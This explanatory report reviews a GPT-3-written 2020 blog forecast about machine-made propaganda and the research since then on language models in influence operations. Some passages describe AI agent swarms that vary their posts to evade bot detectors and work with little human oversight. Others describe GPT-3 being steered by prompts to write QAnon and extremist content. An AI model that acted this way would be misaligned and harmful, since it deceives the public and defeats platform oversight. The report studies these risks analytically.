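# The 2020 predictions that GPT-3 would spread mock news, advertising and propaganda, and what happened

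## The July 2020 forecast and the model that wrote it

"OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin" is a blog post dated 18 July 2020 that Manuel Aráoz, a programmer in Buenos Aires and co-founder of the blockchain-software company OpenZeppelin, published on his personal website. GPT-3 is a program that writes text, and the American company OpenAI had opened it to a limited group of testers five weeks earlier. Most of the post reads like an enthusiast's account of posting GPT-3's output to an internet forum and fooling people there. Near the top, the narrator makes the two predictions that this report calls the July 2020 forecast. The first is that people will widely use GPT-3 to "pretend the author of a text is a person of interest". The second is that this will set off a "creative gold rush among talented amateurs", who will train similar models for mock news, "researched journalism",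 advertising, politics and propaganda. At the end, Aráoz reveals that GPT-3 wrote the whole article.

### How Aráoz made the post

Aráoz had received access to GPT-3 the day before. He prompted it with text from his homepage: a short biography that mentions cryptocurrencies and machine learning, the heading "Blog", the date, the title about bitcoin, three tags and a two-sentence summary. The prompt ended with "Full text:", and GPT-3 wrote the rest. By his account, he ran it fewer than ten times, until the style somewhat resembled his own. He then published the result, changing only the spacing and formatting and adding a cover picture.

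The text Aráoz typed in included the comparison with bitcoin and the idea that GPT-3 was disruptive, but it didn't mention news, advertising, politics or propaganda, so the forecast did not come from him.

The post makes false claims about events and technology that anyone could have checked in 2020. It says OpenAI released GPT-3 "into the open-source wild", which OpenAI had not done. It also names GPT-2 and "PTB" as GPT-3's predecessors, but PTB is the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that researchers use to test language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used it for that purpose. The experiments that the post describes on the forum bitcointalk.org never took place. Aráoz had not used the forum in years, and the narrator dates his daily posts there to May, before OpenAI had announced outside access. The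 text says it will provide a table of results and some screenshots, but GPT-3 produced neither. The post also contradicts itself by describing GPT-3 as popular on the forum and gaining followers, then saying a few paragraphs later that its replies tend to be neither relevant nor grammatical.

### Language models and prompts

These errors make sense once one knows how the program works. GPT-3 is a language model: a program that, after training on a large amount of text, predicts what comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write it as a conditional probability distribution:

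$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

Here $w_1 \dots w_n$ are the tokens so far (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an article, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same beginning leads to a different article each time, so Aráoz could have several versions to choose from.

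The model continues the text that the user supplies, called the prompt, and no step in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. This prompt included the biography of a cryptocurrency programmer and a summary that promised "early experiments", so the continuation was likely to describe experiments, and a bitcoin forum was a likely place for them. Enthusiastic posts about new technology usually contain predictions, so this one does too. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, had already described that model as "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the preceding text.

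GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample, though on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training text came mostly from web pages from 2016 to 2019. These dates explain some of the post's mistakes. The text could include articles about GPT-2 but none about GPT-3's release. Because OpenAI had eventually published the full GPT-2 model and its code, it was natural to guess in 2019 that GPT-3 would be open source too.

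For users, GPT-3's size mattered less than the ability that came with it to pick up a task from a few examples. Developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, typically thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from ten to a hundred examples in the prompt, with no further training, which they called few-shot learning. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 had scored 4%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% with an instruction alone and 29.9% with examples in the prompt. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 36.6% on that test, but on another set of trivia questions GPT-3 outscored fine-tuned models.

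The forecast describes amateurs who train their own models. That was the older way of working, and GPT-3 was then making it unnecessary for many purposes. Aráoz, for example, got an article by pasting in a few lines from his website, without training a model.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 repeated itself, became incoherent and contradicted itself over longer passages, much as it does in the post. But they also found that people had difficulty telling its short news articles from human ones.

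### Hosted and open models

An amateur's ability to train or alter a model depended on access to it. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, and users sent it text and got text back through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. Customers' fees would help pay for research, the models were too large and costly for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off access. It promised to cut off spammers and people faking grassroots support. OpenAI had at first held GPT-2 back, then released larger and larger versions. It later said in a comment to a US government agency that it published the full weights once it had observed no significant misuse.

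Weights are a model's trained parameters, and an open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model's host can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The developer also cannot recall it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

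The difference also skews the evidence. A host can see what its customers do and publish what it finds, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the spread and use of open models are difficult to track. A longer record of abuse on hosted models than on open ones may therefore reflect where abuse was easier to observe.

### Influence operations

"Propaganda" is the loosest word in the forecast. Researchers mostly study something narrower, influence operations, which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message can be true or false, and anyone can send it. For example, a government that uses fake accounts to spread a true story among its own citizens is running an influence operation.

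François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, divided such campaigns into actors (the people behind them), behaviour (the deceptive techniques that make a few people look like many) and content (the messages). One of her examples illustrates all three. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread a hoax about a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, with videos and a website to support it. The accounts seemed unconnected but were acting together to imitate a spreading local panic. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but the platforms and the US government took years to name the actor, the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg that ran fake accounts. In 2020, a Brookings article proposed adding a D, for distribution, to this ABC framework.

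Most of the disagreement about machine-written propaganda is over whether language models, besides producing content, change who runs campaigns or how they run them.

### What the forecast claims

The forecast contains several claims that can come true or fail independently of one another. The table gives each of them a test.

| Claim | It holds if |
|---|---|
| People pass off machine-written text as a known person's | they publish it under the name of a real person whom the audience recognises; invented personas do not count here |
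| Talented amateurs take the lead | individuals with no company, party or state behind them account for the early uses or for most of them |
| The amateurs train similar models | they train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one; prompting a hosted model is use, not training |
| Mock news | the text fills sites or articles that look like news and have no reporting behind them, as satire or to deceive |
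| "Researched journalism" | the text appears as the product of reporting or research, whether or not anyone did any |
| Advertising | businesses publish it to sell things, including in sponsored content (articles that an advertiser pays for and that look like editorial matter) and in pages that exist to catch search traffic |
| Politics | candidates, parties or campaign groups use it in their own name |
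| Propaganda | influence operations use it |
| Use becomes wide | many unconnected operators do it, or it makes up a sizeable share of some kind of text; a few striking cases are not enough |

Some of these tests depend on how the forecast is interpreted. The claim about impersonation literally concerns only GPT-3, but excluding the models that replaced it would be pedantic. Fine-tuning has to count as training because an amateur could not afford to develop a leading system from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The quotation marks around "researched journalism" suggest a pretence of research, though this reading can't be confirmed.

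The forecast gives no dates or quantities. Its only indication of time is "eventually", so strictly speaking it can be confirmed but not refuted. The evidence up to late 2026 covers a little over six years, which is long enough to see the general direction of events. A claim that still has no support after that time looks weak.

The forecast also contains nothing about persuasion. The only consequences it lists are "unpredictable and amusing effects on various communities". The rest is about who makes the text and why, so a large volume of machine-written propaganda would completely fulfil the forecast even if it changed nobody's mind.

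### What a sampled forecast is worth

GPT-3's forecast did not express a belief held for reasons, as readers would assume of a person who wrote "I predict". Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model trained only on raw text, as GPT-3 was in 2020, has no beliefs of its own, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" behind its output. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object answers a player's questions and then reveals the object. If it generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Another run of Aráoz's prompt might likewise have produced a narrator with other predictions.

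Contemporaries noticed that editing or selection could have shaped the post. On the programmers' forum The Daily WTF, in a thread with the same title as the post, *OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin*, one participant suspected so much editing that Aráoz deserved to be named co-author, and another remarked how easy it would be to generate a hundred articles and keep the best. The host of *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm a16z, listed the post among "cherry-picked examples". Aráoz described a more modest selection, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. He chose for style, not for how accurate the predictions seemed. After revealing that GPT-3 had written the post, he called the model a major advance and expected "very strange times", but he did not endorse the post's predictions about a gold rush or propaganda.

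The forecast is better evidence of what people were already writing. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 had listed possible malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and faked social media content. These overlap with the forecast, and the announcement falls within the years that GPT-3's training text covers. The model was probably recombining that discussion, though the link to any particular page is a guess. The amateurs and their gold rush are not on OpenAI's list and sound more like the talk around cryptocurrencies, which the prompt had mentioned.

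In their own section on misuse, Brown and colleagues gave evidence and reasoning that a reader can dispute. They monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. They found talk of misuse after GPT-2's release but no successful deployments since. They saw no immediate threat from less skilled actors, but expected more reliable and steerable models to attract malicious users eventually. The July 2020 forecast gives no reasoning, so even if it proves right, it is weak evidence that GPT-3 can forecast. It remains useful as a short, dated list of what people expected from cheap machine-written text.

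Those who did reason about the question reached different conclusions. Some hold that cheap, fluent text would transform propaganda by drawing in new people and letting propagandists afford what used to cost too much. Others answer that text was never scarce, and that propaganda is limited by the demand for it and the means of getting it to readers. A third view is that text generation mainly saves labour, so the same operators do the same work with fewer writers.

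## The view that cheap text would transform propaganda

This view is based on the amount of writing that propaganda requires. Until 2019, people had to do nearly all of it, and someone had to hire, pay and supervise them. That year, OpenAI began to act on the worry that machines would take over this work, although there was little evidence yet that they would.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

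OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models write more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to learn what people did with each version before it released the next. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give people time to become warier of what they read.

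The company sorted potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might have an ideological motive or just be curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, security researchers' term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, many of them working for states.

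OpenAI could observe the lower two tiers by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people there discussing how to misuse GPT-2. Most of this discussion followed the press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse in public forums and nobody clearly sharing malicious code. By November there had been some discussion of spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), but no sign that anyone had started building anything.

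Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought, but they limited this conclusion to what they could see. State-backed groups don't plan their work on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring is therefore mainly evidence about amateurs, the group predicted in July 2020 to take the lead. It also covers only the first nine months of a model that was awkward to use.

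They expected trouble later because getting GPT-2 to produce convincing text consistently took a lot of human supervision, which created an incentive to build a public service that would do it at scale. They compared such a service to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled people join attacks that overload websites. They called it "a substantial threat" but would not guess when it might appear. Seven months later OpenAI opened its own text-generating service, the GPT-3 API, though it restricted who could use it and for what.

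### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they returned to the question of misuse and considered its applications, actors and incentives. The applications they listed included misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and government procedures, and the invented stories that con artists use to win a victim's trust. They argued that many of these are limited by the need to find people who can write well enough. A model that writes well reduces that need, so they found GPT-3's convincing short news articles concerning.

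The new evidence on actors was that threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups that stood to gain from language models. The researchers suggested that such groups might not use them because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling what a model writes about were at a very early stage.

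"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" predicted that malicious users would take more interest in language models as the models became more reliable, but gave no date. Suppose that a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. It saves a great deal of labour, but somebody still has to read every post to catch the nonsense, which limits how fast the operation can grow.

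### The arguments of 2020

Others thought the change was closer. DiResta (2020) made the argument most vividly in *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, an article for The Atlantic. Renée DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had analysed Russian influence operations for the US Senate. She began with an operation that its writing had exposed.

In 2016 a freelance journalist called Alice Donovan began sending articles to CounterPunch, a left-leaning American website, which published a handful. A Washington Post reporter later told the editor that the FBI suspected Donovan was an invention of Russian military intelligence. The editors reviewed her work and found plagiarism, some of it from Sophia Mangal of the Inside Syria Media Center, who turned out not to exist either. The operators needed more articles than they could write, so they copied, and text searches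 exposed the copying. A later Russian operation, PeaceData, used computer-generated faces instead of stolen photographs and hired real American freelancers to write original articles. These freelancers could describe the operation to others, and some gave interviews after Facebook shut it down in September 2020.

A language model would solve both problems, since it writes original text and can't give interviews. DiResta predicted that machine-written content "will eliminate those tells" and that operators far less sophisticated than the Russian government would eventually be able to generate fake tweets and opinion pieces. She noted that commenters paid by Chinese authorities to praise the government were already writing an estimated 450 million comments a year by hand by 2016, and she expected the supply of such text to become "essentially infinite".

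DiResta was less definite about the consequences, writing that they "could be significant" and that the effect on liberal democracies was "unclear". She acknowledged that very few of the Syrian centre's articles had reached a mass audience, but argued that an operation also succeeds if it only spreads cynicism or confusion. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to test, because almost any large volume of text will confuse somebody. DiResta also prompted GPT-3 for a forecast and printed the result, according to which generated media would add confusion but were unlikely, for the moment, to match traditional media in promoting political messages. This was more cautious than the forecast in Aráoz's post two months earlier, which came from a different prompt.

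The argument that GPT-3 would help new groups produce propaganda rested on better evidence. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, which took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. A model trained on white-supremacist manifestos always sounded like a manifesto, and the researchers could not easily switch it to another ideology. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) found that a few examples in GPT-3's prompt could replace this training.

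The researchers also asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret Satanic elite. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered neutrally and wrote that there was no evidence that the anonymous figure behind the theory worked in military intelligence. After the researchers added three slanted questions and answers to the top of the prompt, it called the figure a high-level government insider, and its other answers also supported the theory. GPT-3 could also imitate threads from a neo-Nazi forum, with several distinct voices, and write Russian posts from English instructions. All the published samples came from the first or second attempt, which makes it less likely that the researchers selected unusually good results.

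McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and thought the main danger was unregulated copies of the model. Without safeguards, they wrote, "successful and efficient weaponization" was likely. They compared the model's text with features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as the appearance of a large and active movement, but they did not show it to readers, so they could not say whether it would radicalise anyone. They recommended a survey to find out how believable it was. They also suggested that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make synthetic text less effective.

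Some observers in 2020 expected cheap machine-written text to spread well beyond propaganda, much as plastic goods had spread once they cost almost nothing to make. Generating a hundred pages with GPT-3 took only a few cents' worth of electricity. They predicted that writers would have less work, and that those who remained would spend more of their time writing prompts and combining the results. They also predicted more cheap novels, junk journal articles and clickbait, and expected websites funded by advertising to tailor their text automatically to each reader. They stated most of these predictions as fact, but said only that disinformation "may" get a boost.

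### The Georgetown experiments

By 2021 researchers were designing tests around propaganda itself. OpenAI gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University free access to GPT-3, and CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* that May. The work took six months, according to Knight (2021), in *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers*. The study's central idea was the human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, GPT-3 produces the text, and the person selects and edits the best of it. The researchers chose six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

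| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write varied short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story that fits a given worldview | Did well; fine-tuning made results consistent |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Did reasonably well with little help, in a small test |
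| Seeding | Invent stories that could start a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated QAnon's style; how followers would react is unknown |
| Wedging | Write messages that aim to divide people by race, religion or another group identity | With a human, produced credible messages in minutes, with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Change people's views on a political issue | With a human, shifted survey answers on two issues |

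Longer pieces were harder to control. For the elaboration task, the researchers gave GPT-3 headlines in the styles of The New York Times, The Epoch Times and the Chinese state-run Global Times, and used their own classifier to judge whether the articles matched. Only 52% of the New York Times articles did, and a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-2 did much better. Extreme headlines steered GPT-3 more effectively than neutral ones. GPT-3 also tended to wander and to adopt extreme views, which would be serious faults in a newspaper, but CSET considered them less of a handicap in disinformation.

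The persuasion test concerned the withdrawal of US troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. Respondents read short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. After five such messages, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled, but this could be a small number of people if few opposed them to begin with. The survey also showed respondents the messages directly, whereas a real campaign has to find its own readers. A later experiment, summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), supports the basic finding. In that experiment, GPT-3's propaganda articles were nearly as persuasive as real ones.

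CSET's study concluded that GPT-3 would help people running disinformation operations produce moderate- to high-quality messages on a far larger scale, but would not replace all of them. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the study, explained in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that with this scale, operators could try many variants of a message and keep the ones that worked. The study added that senior managers in a future campaign may give instructions to a machine instead of supervising teams of writers.

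The researchers judged that China and Russia could certainly deploy such a system and almost certainly train one, but found it hard to know whether either would choose to. They regarded their results as a low estimate, since a real adversary would have more resources and fewer scruples. They called this future plausible but not inevitable. Buchanan also thought open versions of GPT-3 were likely to appear, and Axios reported that Huawei researchers had already built a Chinese-language equivalent that they planned to give away.

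Because machine writing blends in so well, CSET recommended targeting the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread it. An operation with unlimited text would still need these, so the advice is harder to reconcile with the idea that the supply of text is what limits propaganda.

### Seven predicted changes

The most systematic version of the view came from a workshop in October 2021, where OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought together 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. Goldstein and colleagues, including DiResta, published their own conclusions in January 2023. They used François's division of disinformation into actors, behaviour and content, and predicted seven changes. The last column of the table gives the verb they used to explain each change.

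| Part of a campaign | Predicted change | Reason | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, and more kinds of them | Lower costs make campaigns attractive to people who stayed out before | may |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | Firms that automate their writing gain an edge | may |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow larger | Automated text makes them easier to scale up | will |
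| Behaviour | Existing tactics become cheaper | Operators can test messages across platforms at lower cost | may |
| Behaviour | New tactics appear | Models can write for one person in real time, for example as a chatbot | may |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models can outwrite propagandists who don't know the target's language or culture | may |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Each message has its own wording, so investigators can't search for copied text | will |

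Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident only in the general claim that language models would be useful for influence operations. They called it "unclear" how propagandists would use them. They concluded that a significant effect was likely, but acknowledged some speculation. Even their two predictions that use "will" are about what becomes possible. A campaign may stay small even when it is easier to enlarge, and the behavior of its accounts may still expose it even if none of its text is copied.

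The prediction that language models would bring new actors into propaganda had two examples to support it, each the work of one person. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers later could not tell them from real ones. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and had it publish more than 30,000 posts there. Both examples show that an individual could use a language model this way, but they are weak evidence that many would, since the student was running a study and the 4chan model's creator was a machine-learning researcher.

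The prediction about firms for hire has a more practical basis, because political clients were already hiring marketing and public-relations companies to run influence operations. These companies have legitimate uses for a language model, so a host that screens its customers will probably approve them, and the political client never has to apply for access.

The argument about content was that a language model could let a small group post large numbers of messages with varied text. Around 2016, operators made topics trend by having many bots post identical text. Twitter then gave bots less weight in its trending lists, and some state propagandists moved to a smaller number of carefully developed personas, which take far more work. In one demonstration, a model was given a few example tweets and a link from a Russian-backed operation in Ghana, and it wrote a new tweet comparable to the operation's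 most shared one. In a field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some issues and equally often on others. A rough calculation also suggested that using a model would be cheaper for some campaigns.

Goldstein and colleagues listed several factors that could speed up or slow adoption, including whether governments would invest in models for propaganda and whether norms against such use would become established. They also asked when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. Computer-generated profile pictures had become common in influence operations after websites began offering them at a click, and the same might happen with text. They described a world in which no free online tool could generate top-quality text at scale. About two months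 before their report appeared, OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public, a chatbot that anyone could use without learning to write careful prompts.

### From text to swarms

Since then, people who hold this view have focused less on how propaganda is written and more on how campaigns are run. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, describes a threat from groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act as well as to write. The agents in a malicious swarm have lasting identities and memories. They pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little human supervision.

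In most of the 2020 arguments, a person was in charge and used a machine to write. A swarm of AI agents would also take over much of that person's job. Schroeder and colleagues pointed to five advances that could make this possible. One operator could coordinate thousands of personas. The agents could map a social network and choose which communities to enter. They could vary their language and posting times to get past detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. They could test huge numbers of message variants and spread the most effective ones. They could also stay in a community for as long as it took to shift its discussions.

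The first harm they describe is false consensus. Agents join many separate communities and express the same opinion in the style of each. People who judge an opinion partly by how many of their peers seem to hold it then change their minds, and may repeat it themselves. Swarms of agents could also send a journalist or politician tailored abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger.

Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize", especially on platforms that reward coordinated messaging. They say some related activity has already begun, including deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network is aimed at the software that collects training text for language models.

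Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign to show what swarms of AI agents might overcome. One per cent of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits on cost, speed and experimentation when people do the work. But the figures fit at least as well with the explanation that the agency had plenty of content and could not get it to new readers, in which case more text would not have helped. Their case therefore depends on agents being better than people at finding and holding an audience, a much stronger claim than that agents write cheaply.

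*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. It also tightened the definition of a swarm so that researchers could test it. The agents must coordinate, adapt and divide the work among themselves, so AI-written posts or centrally managed fake personas alone do not qualify. Small open models on ordinary computers can already cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice, but nobody has tested them in a real-world coordinated campaign.

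The paper is about Africa. In the UN telecommunications agency's Africa region, an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm may still matter, because those online include many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders who shape what everyone else hears. They expect hybrid operations in the near future, in which people provide the strategy, local languages and access to platforms, and use models for volume, translation and variety. Georgetown's researchers had tested a similar human-machine team five years earlier.

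## The view that demand and distribution set the limit

Sceptics accept that language models make text easy to produce, but they doubt that propagandists were ever short of it. False and slanted writing was plentiful before 2020, and most of it had few readers.

Few people made this argument about GPT-3 when it was new. An article by The Next Web (2021), replying to Knight's report on the Georgetown experiments, noted that a viable disinformation campaign needs a lot more than GPT-3. Later sceptics made the same point with better evidence. The article also claimed that an ordinary person can make up plausible nonsense more cheaply and quickly than the world's most powerful text generator, which was probably wrong even then, since GPT-3's text cost almost nothing to generate. In his 2021 Harper's essay "Bad News", which The New Atlantis later took up, Joseph Bernstein blamed the alarm over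 disinformation in general on a "Big Disinfo" of think tanks, universities and prestigious media.

### More misinformation

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), the main statement of this view, came out after ChatGPT. It examined fears that generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, audio or video, would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

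They argued that a larger supply of misinformation would spread further only if misinformation were scarce or people wanted more of it than they could find, and they thought neither was true. Misinformation costs little to make, is rarely behind a paywall and already exists in large amounts that nobody notices. The people who want it are easy to satisfy because they care more about the broad narrative than the particular story. A false article also has no effect until somebody sees it, and people don't gain reading time when more articles appear.

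Simon, Altay and Mercier supported this with studies of what people read. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group have the same access to it as everyone else, but they trust institutions less or are strongly partisan. Similarly, conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in every country, but they are more popular where there is more corruption.

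*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, lists studies that measured how concentrated its audience and sharing are. One tracked the web browsing of 140,000 Americans during 2018. About 21% visited a fake-news site, but 1% made 65.3% of all page visits to such sites. In another study, of Twitter in late 2020, 0.3% of users shared 80% of the fake news.

One objection is that these averages hide a small group that can still do harm. The tweets of that 0.3% reached 5.2% of the American registered voters on Twitter. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper on generative AI and elections, that heavy consumers go looking for misinformation and already find it, so a larger supply should make little difference to them. This answers only part of the objection, because it does not show that the group is harmless.

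Goldstein and colleagues, who expected language models to change propaganda, agreed that limiting supply is only a partial solution while demand stays the same. But they argued that people want information that is cheap and useful to them, and rarely ask for falsehoods as such. Propagandists can provide this information without keeping to the facts. If that is right, demand for propaganda could grow well beyond a small, committed group.

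### A test from the 2024 election

The 2024 US presidential election allowed a fairly direct test of whether supply was the limit, because machine-written text had become common by then. The search-marketing company Graphite examined 65,000 English-language articles and found that the share mostly written by machine rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch and peaked at about half in November 2024, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). If supply had been the limit, people should have been reading more from untrustworthy sites.

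*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* combined surveys with the browsing records of 1,069 American adults, covering about six million visits. Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, reported the figures from a conference talk by Ross Dahlke. The share of people who visited at least one untrustworthy site fell from 44% around the 2016 election to 26% in 2020 and about 16% in 2024. AI-generated untrustworthy sites reached more people in 2024 than in 2020, but they made up a small fraction of the total.

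However, in Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites*, an April 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, 56% thought that exposure to untrustworthy sites had risen since 2020 and only 8% thought it had fallen.

The fall also fits the claim about distribution. Facebook was the source of 16% of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016, but 3% in the later elections. The sites lost a source of readers, and cheaper writing did not make up for it. However, the people who still visited these sites in 2024 did so more often than before, which fits the sceptics' view less well. AI-generated sites were too small a part of the total to explain much of this increase, but it means that the most committed readers had not reached their limit in 2020.

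Browsing records leave out most of what people see inside social media apps and private messages. The platforms hold that data, so it is hard to judge whether a lack of evidence there means a lack of influence. Naughton (2026), in *'AI swarms' are mass-producing credible misinformation. Democracy may get stung*, complained that X doesn't publish how many of its accounts are bots. Simon and Altay concede that researchers' access to data from platforms and AI companies is shrinking or has disappeared, which makes such influence harder to study. This weakens their conclusions about social media, but not the figures on websites, which came from the users' own devices.

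### Better misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better writing would help propagandists much. Producers of misinformation could already make their work look more reliable but often didn't bother, perhaps because polish makes a message less accessible or less authentic. Photoshop had long made convincing fake images possible, yet fact-checkers still struggled mostly with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Most people would also never see the improved misinformation, because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets.

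Because reliable content is so much more common, they wrote, generative AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the overall balance towards misinformation. If people see 50 reliable articles for every misleading one, a 1% gain in readers for reliable news adds as many views as a 50% gain for misinformation. But this calculation leaves out the consequences of those views, and one false story about a polling station may matter more than 50 accurate ones about the weather.

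The comparison also depended on reliable outlets benefiting from the technology. Two years later, Simon and Altay conceded that cheaper high-quality output probably helps producers of misinformation more, because news organisations have a reputation to lose and adopt AI cautiously. They now put more weight on the source. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a high-quality video from an average social media user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Improving an unknown website's articles with a language model can hardly make readers trust the site. This argument would hold even if readers found machine-written text entirely convincing, as some persuasion experiments suggest they might.

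Another objection is that the damage comes from distrust, which a count of fakes would miss. If anything could be fake, people may stop believing what is real, and politicians can dismiss true evidence as fabricated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim that photographs of Kamala Harris's crowds were AI fakes went viral, although thousands of people had seen the crowds, as the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out. In Sudan, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found relatively few actual deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), but people's suspicion that other material was fake amplified the deepfakes' impact.

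Simon and Altay reply that politicians have always denied inconvenient evidence, and that whether a denial works depends mainly on how much people already trust the politician. They also expect people who doubt what they see online to turn to sources they consider authoritative. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested a similar idea with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). They showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted news less, including the Süddeutsche itself, but their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5%. After five months, their subscription cancellation rate was about a third lower than the comparison group's.

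The sceptics' argument applies well to readers who already have a newspaper they value, but much less to people in a country like Sudan, where war and propaganda leave fewer such sources.

### Tailored misinformation and the cost of an audience

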